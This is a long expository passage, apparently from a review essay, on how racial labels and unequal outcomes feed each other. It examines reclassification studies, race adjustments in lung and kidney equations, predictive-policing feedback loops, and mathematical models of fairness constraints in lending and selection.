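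Saperstein and Penner doubt that a Hispanic box would have fixed this. They point to a second survey, which replaced "other" with American Indian and Asian categories, where 4.5 percent of labels still changed between two rounds. That survey had no Hispanic box either, so it does not answer the objection. Gullickson argues more convincingly that if interviewers who must label a Hispanic man white or "other" choose "other" more often once he is poor, their choices still show how they link whiteness with status. But this is evidence about the boundary of the white category and reveals little about who counts as Black.

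The claim that prison makes people more likely to be classified as Black has held up worst. Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, reanalysed the survey data used in an earlier article by Saperstein and Penner and found that respondents were no more likely to be labelled Black when interviewed in jail or prison. Of the 620 respondents ever interviewed there, 61 were labelled white less often while incarcerated than before they first went in, and another 61 were labelled white more often, by almost exactly the same amount. Saperstein and Penner responded that, in fixed-effects models of another survey, interviewers classified men as Black more often after an arrest. Hannon and DeFina answered that unpublished results from other data could not validate the published ones.

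Better evidence that status affects perception comes from an experiment by Jonathan Freeman, Saperstein, Penner and others. They showed people the same faces above either a business suit or a janitor's overalls and asked them to click on a race. The clothing changed some of the answers. Even when people chose "white" for a face above overalls, they moved the mouse closer to the "black" box on the way. Random error cannot explain this, since the experimenters chose the clothes. But a judgement from a picture in a laboratory may not last once an official has met the person or can look up an earlier record.

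A later analysis of the survey, Rademakers and van Hoorn's *How Racial Measures Affect the Estimation of Racial Inequality* (2024), also finds an effect with fixed effects included. Interviewers were more likely to relabel people of colour as white when their incomes rose. The analysis combines "black" and "other" into one group, and in Saperstein and Penner's counts 88 percent of the moves into white came from "other". So this result, too, is probably mostly about Hispanic people.

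Estimates of racial inequality also depend on how race is recorded. The racial gap in home ownership was more than 40% larger with interviewers' latest labels than with respondents' own descriptions from 1979. Most of the variation between measures depended on who assigned the label, and part of it on when.

The studies support a modest version of the shortcut. Signs of status can influence how others classify someone whose racial label is already uncertain, mainly at the boundary between white and Hispanic. There is little good evidence that hardship leads others to see someone as Black whom they previously saw as white. For Black Americans, the cycle therefore has to work through reification instead.

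### Death certificates

Survey interviewers' racial labels have few consequences, but those on death certificates feed into national statistics. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* (Noymer, Penner and Saperstein, 2011) compares nearly 23,000 American certificates from 1993 with a later survey of each dead person's relatives. The recorded race differed in 1.1 percent of all cases, and in 8.8 percent of cases where the certificate listed the person as American Indian.

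The disagreements between death certificates and relatives' reports followed stereotypes. Among people whose relatives reported the same race, those who had died of cirrhosis had 2.9 times the odds of being recorded as American Indian on their death certificates, and homicide victims had 2.4 times the odds of being recorded as Black. With controls for income, occupation, region and many other factors, these figures rose to 3.5 and 4.4. Noymer and colleagues suggest that medical examiners and funeral directors draw on what they know about who usually dies in which way.

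This may be right, but the objection illustrated by Gullickson's simulation also applies to this study. The study compares different people while controlling for one imperfect report of race, and it can't use a fixed-effects model because each person dies only once. In 1993 Black Americans were 6.6 times as likely as white Americans to die by homicide, a much wider gap than the two-to-one difference in the simulation, so random mistakes in relatives' reports of race could create a large false effect.

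Even if the whole effect is real, it changes the national figures little. The researchers estimate that relatives would have given a different race for 204 (1.6 percent) of the 12,937 homicide victims whom official statistics counted as Black, which is too few to account for a 6.6-fold gap.

### Changes in how people describe themselves

Much larger datasets now exist, though they record how people describe themselves, not how others classify them. In *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025) linked the 2010 census answers of 22.9 million adults to a later Census Bureau survey and found that 6.9 percent gave a different race or ethnicity the second time. Among non-Hispanic people, over 98 percent of those who first reported being white kept their answer, compared with 93 percent of those who reported being Black and only 35 percent of those who reported more than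 one race.

Each additional $10,000 of income was associated with a 3 percent lower rate of change in recorded race, and the same pattern held for changes between Black and white. This finding is about how often recorded race changes, so it differs from the claim that "money whitens", which is about the direction of change. Some answers also differed between the census and a survey from the same year, when few people's circumstances can have changed much, so part of the 6.9 percent must come from the forms or from who filled them in.

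Saperstein and Penner found that, among people who had reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, those who had received welfare had 46 percent higher odds of still calling themselves Hispanic in 2002. If better-off people leave a category, the people who remain look less successful on average than the original group was. Part of this pattern may have existed from the start, since people with only one Hispanic grandparent may have been both richer and less attached to the label.

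### Race in lung equations

Reification is clearer in medicine, because doctors wrote racial differences into equations and then used the equations to decide who was ill. Lung tests are the oldest example. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Taller people blow out more, so doctors compare the result with the volume an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Many of these equations also used race.

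*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces the practice of reporting spirometer results by race back to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who defended slavery and was the first to do so. He put the "deficiency" of Black people's lungs at 20 percent. After the Civil War, a study of Union soldiers found a gap of 4 to 12 percent, which Charles Darwin cited as evidence of racial differences. None of these figures could distinguish inborn differences in lung capacity from the effects of slavery and poverty.

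In 1974, Rossiter and Weill compared Black and white asbestos workers and proposed a factor of 1.132 for adapting white lung-function standards to Black people. They attributed the difference between the groups to body build. Dividing by their factor lowers the expected volume by about 12 percent, which can change a diagnosis. For example, if a man blows out 3 litres in a second and the equation predicts 4 litres for a white man of his age and height, he reaches 75 percent of the expected volume. If the technician enters him as Black, the expected volume falls to 3.53 litres and he reaches 85 percent. With a cutoff of 80 percent, he would be diagnosed with a lung problem only if the technician entered him as white.

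The adjustment could keep Black patients from getting a diagnosis, a treatment or a disability payment, but it also helped some Black workers. In 1978 the federal safety standard for cotton dust required a racial adjustment so that employers would not reject Black applicants because of low readings. Regulators could require the adjustment to prevent discrimination without believing that the gap was natural, even though the same adjustment could serve in a clinic as a claim about Black bodies.

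The racial adjustment of lung measurements dates from the nineteenth century, but in a 1990 survey of 181 North American laboratories, 53 percent made no such correction. The main American and European lung societies began recommending race-specific equations only in 2005. The 2012 version had separate equations for white, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average of the four for everyone else. Researchers had ascribed some of the racial labels in its data by giving everyone at a study site the same one.

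### What the new lung equation assumes

In 2022 researchers combined the four groups, with equal weight for each, into a single equation that does not use race. The societies now recommend it for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that it still contains an assumption about why the groups differ. If a low average in Black people comes entirely from pollution, hard jobs and other harm, doctors should hold them to the white standard. If none of it does, the old Black standard was right. The new equation falls somewhere between the two:

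share of the gap treated as harm = (new standard − old Black standard) ÷ (old white standard − old Black standard)

For Black adults in an American health survey, the new standard closes 62 percent of the gap between the old standards. If the old standards differed by half a litre, the expected value for a Black patient would rise by 0.31 litres. An earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others estimated that social conditions explain 26.3 percent of the gap, which would justify a rise of only 0.13 litres. That estimate covers only what a survey can measure, and including unrecorded harm would raise it, so the unexplained part of the gap is not evidence of an inborn difference.

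If low lung volumes were harmless in Black people, Black people should outlive white people with the same lung volume. In 2012, Burney and Hooper found that the risk of death at a given volume was the same for both groups.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi warn against relying too heavily on such results. They tested a deliberately unrealistic equation that predicts the same lung volume for everyone, regardless of age or height. Given one person who died within ten years and one who did not, it ranked their risk correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the new equation and 60 percent for the old. It probably did well because lung volume falls with age and old people die sooner. Race can mislead in the same way, since Black Americans die earlier for many reasons unrelated to their lungs. The death rates are therefore evidence against calling the gap harmless, but they do not show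 what causes it.

Removing race from the equation also harms some Black people. Black applicants for jobs such as firefighting now face a higher standard and may fail a test they would previously have passed. Some Black patients with lung cancer may look too weak for surgery. An equation that improves diagnosis can restrict access to work, and no single "correct" equation for both purposes would avoid this.

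### Race in kidney equations and the transplant list

The kidney equations had a simpler effect, because a single cutoff controlled access to a scarce good. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A lower estimate, or eGFR, means worse kidney function. Researchers added a race term to make the estimates more accurate on average, and this term raised the eGFR for Black patients.

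American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. The race term in one widely used equation raised the estimate by 16 percent if the doctor recorded the patient as Black. This would turn a qualifying estimate of 18 into 20.9, and the patient would have to wait until the disease got worse. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

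Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) describes a study of past patient records. Treating Black patients as non-Black in the equation that estimates kidney function put them on the waiting list earlier, but did not change how long they took to reach kidney failure that required dialysis or a transplant.

In 2022 the national transplant network required hospitals to use equations without race for new registrations. This change didn't help Black patients already on the list, so from January 2023 the network let them claim the waiting time they would have had under those equations. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports a study of the results by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with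 5.3 more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black candidates. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, the policy did not reduce transplants for other groups.

The correction to waiting time depended on old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. About 40 percent gained waiting time, including one who gained 21 years, but 38 percent lacked the records to prove their case, and nine patients had died. The correction also cannot restore waiting time to patients who never reached the list.

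Racial differences in transplant waiting time also depend on which equation replaces the race-adjusted one. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that a new equation based on creatinine alone, without race, may do most to reduce these differences. A second new equation, which also omits race but adds a blood protein called cystatin C, still left a difference.

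Courts are now considering who is responsible. In 2026 the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the transplant system, asked to be dismissed from a proposed class action by Black patients. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports the network's argument that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. If that is accurate, the delay depended on the network setting the cutoff, hospitals choosing the equation and doctors ticking the box.

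### Who still defends race in medicine

A growing number of specialties and hospitals have dropped race from their tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two professional societies have refused to remove it from calculators that predict the risks of chest surgery and of fractures from weak bones. They argue that without race the predictions would become less accurate, mostly for the groups that medicine already serves badly. This defence does not require a belief in natural races, because race can improve a prediction by carrying information about how people have lived, as a postcode does.

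Many patients agree. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75 percent were comfortable with a medical calculator using race, but only 47 percent were comfortable with one using a postcode. For lung tests, 40 percent preferred the old equations with race and 28 percent preferred the new one without it. But in a survey of 66 lung specialists in the United States, 64 percent recommended equations without race and 9 percent equations with it.

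Unlike the persistence of official labels, the medical history shows experts measuring an unequal outcome, treating it as a trait of the group and then acting on it. In the kidney case, their action produced further inequality. Two cases chosen because they went wrong cannot show how often this happens in medicine. The cases also show that people can undo reification without first undoing the rest of the cycle. Doctors rewrote both equations within a few years, while American cities were still segregated and Black Americans still had worse health.

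### Data formations

Doctors put race into their equations by name, but Phan and Wark (2021), in *Racial Formations as Data Formations*, argue that machine learning can change race without naming it. They start from Paul Gilroy's suggestion in the 1990s that medical scanning should let people give up the idea of race, because all bodies are the same at the scale of an MRI scan. They do not fully endorse this, but they agree with him that race depends on the techniques people use to represent it.

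Older techniques of racial classification relied mostly on what an observer could see, and facial recognition still does. Other systems use people's tastes, interests and location, at a scale nobody can observe. Phan and Wark call this "post-visual". They claim that such systems produce new racial formations as well as reproducing old ones, and that this makes race harder to contest.

They offer this as a provocation and do not test it. Most of the evidence on existing systems supports a weaker claim. Models that infer race from X-rays, or rate people by their dialect, reproduce existing racial categories using new signals. Facebook's affinity labels come closer to the thesis because Facebook assigned people to the African American group based on their clicks rather than their ancestry. This changed the rule for membership but not the group's name or its place in the housing market.

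A fully new category would be an unnamed group that different companies' systems repeatedly identified and treated worse. Researchers could look for one by comparing how several systems divide the same people. Even then, it is unclear how such a group would become a race. Doctors could attach beliefs to "Black lungs" because they knew who counted as Black, but people cannot form beliefs about a group they don't know exists. An unnamed group could still persist without human beliefs about it if each new model were trained on the previous model's decisions.

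Phan and Wark's argument about contesting race is stronger. Mexican Americans could campaign against their racial category in the 1930s because the word "Mexican" was printed on the census form. When an advertising model groups people by their tastes, they usually do not know that the group exists or who else is in it.

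## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Unequal outcomes can also lead directly to more unequal outcomes, without changing anyone's label. An invented example shows how. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that 50 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1 qualify for a loan. Each year a lender can serve 40 percent of all the people. A loan helps some people to qualify later, for instance by giving them a record of repayment, so the qualified share of each group follows this rule:

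next year's q = 0.8q + 0.2s

Here q is the share of the group that qualifies this year, and s is the share that gets a loan.

If the lender divides the loans in proportion to q, 50 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1 receive a loan. In both groups s equals q, so q does not change from year to year, and the gap between the groups stays at 0.20.

Now suppose the lender favours the stronger group by dividing the loans in proportion to q². The squares are 0.25 and 0.09, so the loans reach 59 percent of group 0 and 21 percent of group 1. The gap in q widens to 0.235 the next year, 0.275 the year after and about 0.62 after ten years. It keeps growing until almost nobody in group 1 qualifies. Groups that started exactly equal would stay equal, but any small difference between them would grow by about 20 percent a year.

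The result depends on whether a group with a lead in the data gets a more than proportional share of the loans. A fairness constraint would change how the lender divides the loans. The result in models of policing, where a burden is allocated, depends on the same condition.

### Predictive policing as an urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police forces use the forecasts to plan patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn, a standard device in probability theory.

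In the urn model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other area add nothing because no officer is there to see them. The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which favours the software.

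If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. An area that begins with 60 of 100 records will keep 60 percent of the patrols on average. The initial gap persists as in the loan example, but here only on average, because the final split is random.

If the crime rates differ, the urn runs away. The chance that the next new record comes from A is:

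n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n is the number of balls for an area and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit. Suppose that λ is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, and that each area has half the balls. B then produces 52.4 percent of new records, which is its correct share. But once B has 52.4 percent of the balls, the officer goes there more often, and B produces 54.8 percent of new records. B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so the split keeps moving towards B. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all patrols go to B.

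The drift can be very slow, however. With these crime rates and an equal start, the formula implies that B would typically reach two thirds of the balls only after its own records had grown about 2,000-fold. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software gives old records less weight. PredPol, a widely used commercial program, does this because it models crimes like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby for a while. Ensign and colleagues therefore gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every round. They then used estimates of drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California, with 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first area had 56.7 percent of this crime but was receiving all of the patrols within 1,000 simulated days.

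Most police data also include crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues showed that these reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives the first Oakland area a long-run share of about 60 percent, close to the correct 56.7. The effect therefore depends heavily on how much of the data comes from patrols. The calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally readily, which may be false where people distrust the police.

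### Correcting the urn

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the analyst discards 90 percent of the crimes that patrols discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, patrols discover nine times as many crimes in A as in B, but the analyst keeps a tenth of those from A and nine tenths of those from B, so both contribute equally to the data. Crimes reported by residents do not need this correction.

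A police force can apply this correction to the data it feeds into PredPol without changing the software. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's uncorrected predictions swung widely and did not settle at the true crime rates. The corrected predictions stayed around the true rates, though with a lot of noise.

The correction accounts for where officers go, but not for what they do there. If officers search more people per hour in one area, they will find more crime there per visit, and the corrected data will still be wrong. The urn model also represents only areas, without people or racial labels. It produces a racial disparity only if people of different races live in different areas, so it assumes the sorting step of the cycle has already happened.

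### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues took their Oakland data from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which applied PredPol's published algorithm to the city's drug crime records. To estimate where drug use really happened, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where mostly non-white and poorer people live. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

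Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent police to each location. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. This part of the simulation contains no feedback, so it shows the algorithm reproducing a disparity already in the records.

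They then added feedback by assuming that police find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sends them and adding these extra crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The size of this effect depends on the 20 percent figure, which was assumed rather than measured.

PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Other critics pointed out that the estimate places drug users where they live, although people do not always take drugs at home. Lum answered both points in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. About 65 percent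 of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She also argued that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong, because extra patrols would make even representative records unrepresentative.

In predictive policing, recorded crimes draw patrols to an area, and those patrols then record more crimes there. This feedback loop applies only to crimes that more patrols would uncover. A burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol car is in the street, so software that predicts burglary has much less of this feedback.

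### Evidence from real deployments

The best field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, and officers did not know which. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

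In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the boxes police patrolled with arrests on days when analysts chose them. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but more crime happened there too. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

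The study by Brantingham and colleagues is evidence that PredPol's software did not make the racial pattern of arrests worse than human planning did. They acknowledge that it does not settle whether both were biased, and it does not cover stops or searches that ended without an arrest. The Markup (2021) notes that the study came from PredPol's founders.

The trial is also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop because the algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted the crime records, the analysts would have worked from the distorted records too. A test for feedback would have to give some districts the software for a year or more and compare them with districts that never had it.

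The Markup examined predictions that PredPol had made for real police forces, which Lum and Isaac had not been able to do. It found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Feedback could explain this, but so could differences in the crimes that residents reported. So far, a proof and a simulation support the existence of a runaway loop in policing, while the field evidence supports only the weaker claim that predictions are unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods.

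### Beliefs that make themselves true

In the loan and policing examples, the groups or areas differ at the start or diverge by chance. Coate and Loury showed in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) that a lasting gap can arise between groups with identical abilities because employers expect one. They developed an idea of Kenneth Arrow's from the 1970s.

In their model, employers decide which workers to promote to a demanding job. Workers can do the job only if they have learned a skill, and the effort or money this takes varies between workers in the same way in both groups, W and B. Employers cannot see who has the skill, only each worker's group and test result. They set a standard for each group based on how many of its members they believe are skilled.

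As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40 percent of skilled workers pass the test and the other 60 percent get an unclear result, while 80 percent of unskilled workers fail and 20 percent get an unclear result. Promoting an unskilled worker costs the employer three times what promoting a skilled one earns. The cost of learning the skill varies among workers and is spread evenly between zero and the full value of the promotion. Employers promote W workers with unclear results, but not B workers with the same results.

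| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of promotion with the skill | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without it | 20% | 0% |
| Workers who find the skill worth learning | 80% | 40% |
| Unclear results per 100 workers | 48 skilled, 4 unskilled | 24 skilled, 12 unskilled |
| Employer's gain from promoting all of these | 48 − 3 × 4 = 36 | 24 − 3 × 12 = −12 |

Learning the skill raises a W worker's chance of promotion by 80 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the 80 percent of W workers with the lowest costs. It raises a B worker's chance by only 40 points, so only 40 percent of B workers learn it. Given these shares, employers are right to accept unclear results from W workers and reject them from B workers. But their belief that fewer B workers have the skill is accurate only because acting on it gave B workers less reason to learn.

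Coate and Loury write the general condition for such a belief as:

π = G(β(s*(π)))

Employers who believe that a share π of a group is skilled set a standard s*(π). Workers then expect a benefit β(s*(π)) from learning, and G(β(s*(π))) is the share of workers whose costs are below that benefit. The belief confirms itself if this share equals π, so that π = G(β(s*(π))). When this equation has several solutions, two identical groups can end up at different ones.

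An employer acting alone cannot escape the feedback loop if workers do not know which employer they will meet, because one firm's fairer standard hardly changes workers' reward for learning. A rule requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would solve the problem, but a regulator usually can't see everything an employer considered.

### When equal promotion rates fail

Coate and Loury therefore examined a rule that a regulator can check, which requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate. This is the fairness criterion demographic parity. The rule ends the stereotype under some conditions but makes it worse under others, including those set by the invented numbers.

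Employers promote 84 of every 100 W workers, including the 4 unskilled ones with unclear results, but only 16 of every 100 B workers. If a rule requires equal promotion rates and W workers make up more than about 81 percent of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to keep the standard for W workers and promote B workers who failed the test. B workers then have a good chance of promotion without the skill, so fewer of them learn it. Over time the skilled share of group B falls from 40 percent to 20 percent. Both groups are promoted at the same rate, but employers have better grounds than before for their low opinion of group B. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

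As a rough rule, they find that the policy works if the test gives little information about who has the skill, or if learning is not worthwhile for the average worker even under the best conditions. They think rewarding workers directly for their advancement would be more reliable, because it raises the return to learning without lowering the standard.

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the model in the laboratory in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*. Their experiments easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, in which the stereotype disappears. Where the theory predicts patronizing, participants did not behave as predicted. This is some reason to doubt the pessimistic result, though a laboratory session cannot reproduce years of schooling or the habits of a real labour market.

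The optimistic result also depends on the groups starting out alike. Krishnamurthy and Edlin, in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, start from groups that are already unequal. If a college applies one cutoff to everyone, and one group has lower scores on average, the admitted students from that group can still be weaker on average, so a stereotype about them can persist even though the rule ignores group membership. Ending the stereotype would require a higher cutoff for the disadvantaged group, which Krishnamurthy and Edlin call perverse. This is a good argument against making the removal of stereotypes the only goal of an admissions policy.

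### Delayed impact after one round

In Coate and Loury's model, workers respond to the standard they expect to face. A loan can also change people's prospects after they receive it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether fairness constraints leave the disadvantaged group better off after one round of lending.

They measure the effect by the change in a group's average credit score. In their main simulation, the score rises by 75 points if a borrower repays and falls by 150 if the borrower defaults. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is:

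75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A borrower gains on average from a loan only if ρ, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. A bank usually needs a higher probability. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at 80 percent. People whose probability of repayment is between 67 and 80 percent would therefore gain on average from a loan that a profit-seeking bank refuses them. A fairness constraint helps when it leads the bank to lend to these people, but does harm when it extends lending to people far below this range.

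Suppose a group of 100 people contains 20 with a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan, 20 with a 70 percent chance and 60 with a 50 percent chance. If a bank lends first to the people most likely to repay, the group's average score changes as follows.

| Loans to the group | Average change in score | Compared with the profit-seeking bank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 | – |
| 40 | +12.0 | Better |
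| 60 | +4.5 | Worse, though still a gain |
| 80 | −3.0 | Worse, and a loss |

Liu and colleagues prove that the curve always has this hill shape if higher scores mean better expected outcomes. They also prove that a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score if it is stricter than its borrowers' interests require. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise the average, lower it or leave it unchanged.

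Demographic parity is most likely to do harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank has to choose one approval rate for everybody and chooses it mainly to suit the larger group. Equality of opportunity often leads to more cautious lending, but it can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank was already approving a larger share of that group's good payers than of the other group's.

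Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate score distributions for Black and white people, to see which cases might occur in practice. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity led the bank to make so many loans to Black borrowers that their average score was expected to fall. Neither equality of opportunity nor maximizing profit lowered it. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and no rule lowered the average.

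The scores are real, but the gains and losses of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and nobody followed the borrowers. The model also leaves out any harm from being refused a loan. If people who are refused turn to more expensive lenders or lose a house, the case for lending more is stronger than the model implies. Liu and colleagues also find that constraints help over a wider range if the scores underrate the disadvantaged group. Such errors do occur. The health-care software that predicted costs, for example, underestimated how ill Black patients were.

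A more direct rule would have the bank accept a limited loss of profit to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible. This rule doesn't require equal rates between groups, but it does require a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers.

Later methods estimate such effects from data. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes systems that train on past records, observe what happens after their decisions and use the estimated delayed effect as a reward in further training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses the delayed effect as a constraint, so a model counts as fair only if its estimated effect stays within a set limit. Both approaches need records of how people fared after earlier decisions. Lenders have repayment records for people who got a loan, but they may know little about what happened to the people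 they refused.

### Equality in the long run

One round of lending cannot show whether two groups eventually become equal. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality*, therefore let the process repeat without end. An institution such as a college selects people from two groups, and the share selected affects how many people in each group are qualified in the next round:

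next π = π · f₁ + (1 − π) · f₀

Here π is the qualified share, f₁ is the proportion of qualified people who stay qualified, and f₀ is the proportion of unqualified people who become qualified. Both proportions depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution selected from that group. The loan example has the same general form, except that the lender had a fixed number of loans, while this institution can select any number of people.

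Without a constraint, the institution accepts every qualified person and nobody else. It can satisfy demographic parity in two ways. Suppose that 60 percent of the advantaged group and 40 percent of the disadvantaged group are qualified. The institution can turn away a third of the qualified people in the advantaged group, so that it accepts 40 percent of each group. Mouzannar and colleagues call this under-acceptance. Or it can accept a third of the unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, so that it accepts 60 percent of each, which they call over-acceptance. The institution chooses over-acceptance if the advantaged group is large or if accepting unqualified people does it little harm, because it would then lose more by turning away qualified people.

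| | Under-acceptance | Over-acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Groups would have become equal without a constraint | They still do, but the institution gains nothing and may lose | They may fail to; if they get there faster, the institution can gain |
| Groups would have stayed unequal | They become equal, but possibly with fewer qualified people | They may not become equal; if they do, at least as many people are qualified |

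The results in the second row also assume that people who are qualified now are at least as likely to be qualified in the next round as those who are not. Under-acceptance then reliably produces equality, but partly by discouraging the group that was ahead. Over-acceptance is more attractive but less certain to produce equality. It fails in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, which arises under a similar condition, a large advantaged group.

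The model places almost no restrictions on f₁ and f₀, and its results depend on them. Over-acceptance can help the group if admission gives unqualified students training they can use, but it can hold the group back, as critics of affirmative action claim, if admission puts those students on courses they cannot follow. Mouzannar and colleagues show that either side of that dispute can be right under different conditions, but finding out which conditions hold in a particular college would require measurements.

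They offer one historical series, on the share of American men and women aged 25 or over with a bachelor's degree. Between 1967 and 2015, it rose from 13 to 32 percent for men and from 8 to 33 percent for women. The series illustrates gradual change toward equality but does not test the model, since many things besides admission rules changed for women in that time. Liu and colleagues study only one round partly because, over longer periods, changes in the economy may matter more than the selection rule.

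### What the models hold fixed

All four models describe how one disparity leads to the next. They differ in what they allow to change.

| Model | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | Crime records and patrols | Crime rates and the areas themselves |
| Coate and Loury | Employers' beliefs and workers' skills | Each worker's group |
| Liu and colleagues | Average credit scores, once | Each person's group and the groups' sizes |
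| Mouzannar and colleagues | The qualified share of each group | The groups' sizes and the way people respond |

In these models, each person's group membership is fixed before the process begins. In Coate and Loury's model, "nature" assigns it. The models therefore leave out ascription, which Benthall and Haynes treat as an event that recurs on every turn of the cycle. They also leave out most of sorting, because the people in them don't move or form friendships. Coate and Loury do mention an earlier model by Loury in which people's earning ability depends on the community where they grow up. In that model, segregation can keep equally able groups unequal in the long run.

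The loan example shows what could happen if labels responded to outcomes. In this hypothetical case, each group starts with 1,000 people, of whom 500 are qualified in group 0 and 300 in group 1. Officials then relabel 5 percent of the qualified people in group 1 as members of group 0, and 5 percent of the unqualified people in group 0 as members of group 1. Fifteen people move to group 0 and 25 move to group 1. Group 0 now has 515 qualified people out of 990, or 52.0 percent, and group 1 has 285 out of 1,010, or 28.2 percent. The gap has grown from 20 to almost 24 points, although nobody's circumstances have changed.

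That is about as much as the q² rule added in its first year. But the 5 percent figure is arbitrary, and the evidence on recorded race suggests that such changes are mainly between white and Hispanic. Holding labels fixed causes little error in a model of inequality between Black and white Americans, at least over a few decades, but could cause large errors in a model that includes Hispanic Americans.

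Reification is harder to add, because it concerns what people believe about the cause of a gap. The employers in Coate and Loury's model hold correct beliefs about how many people in each group are skilled. Coate and Loury remark that it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to a group's inherent limits, and that this mistake seems common in real stereotypes. Their model does not need it, however, because the gap persists even if every employer understands exactly where it comes from.

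The mistake does matter when a single large employer deals with the same workers for years. Coate and Loury note in passing that an employer who understood the process would try different standards, while one who believed in innate differences could keep seeing that belief confirmed. In the invented example, the employer earns 16 units from every 100 B workers under the strict standard. If it starts to accept unclear results while only 40 percent are skilled, its earnings drop to 4. Once workers trust the new standard and 80 percent learn the skill, earnings rise to 68. An employer who thinks the 40 percent is natural expects only the drop from 16 to 4 and has no reason to try.

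## Fairness constraints that use racial labels

A lender can equalize approval rates between two groups only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Benthall and Haynes see a dilemma in this. A system that ignores race learns from unequal data and reproduces the inequality. But using race to correct the inequality means placing people in categories that are unequal by definition, which in their view reifies those categories even if the system treats everybody fairly.

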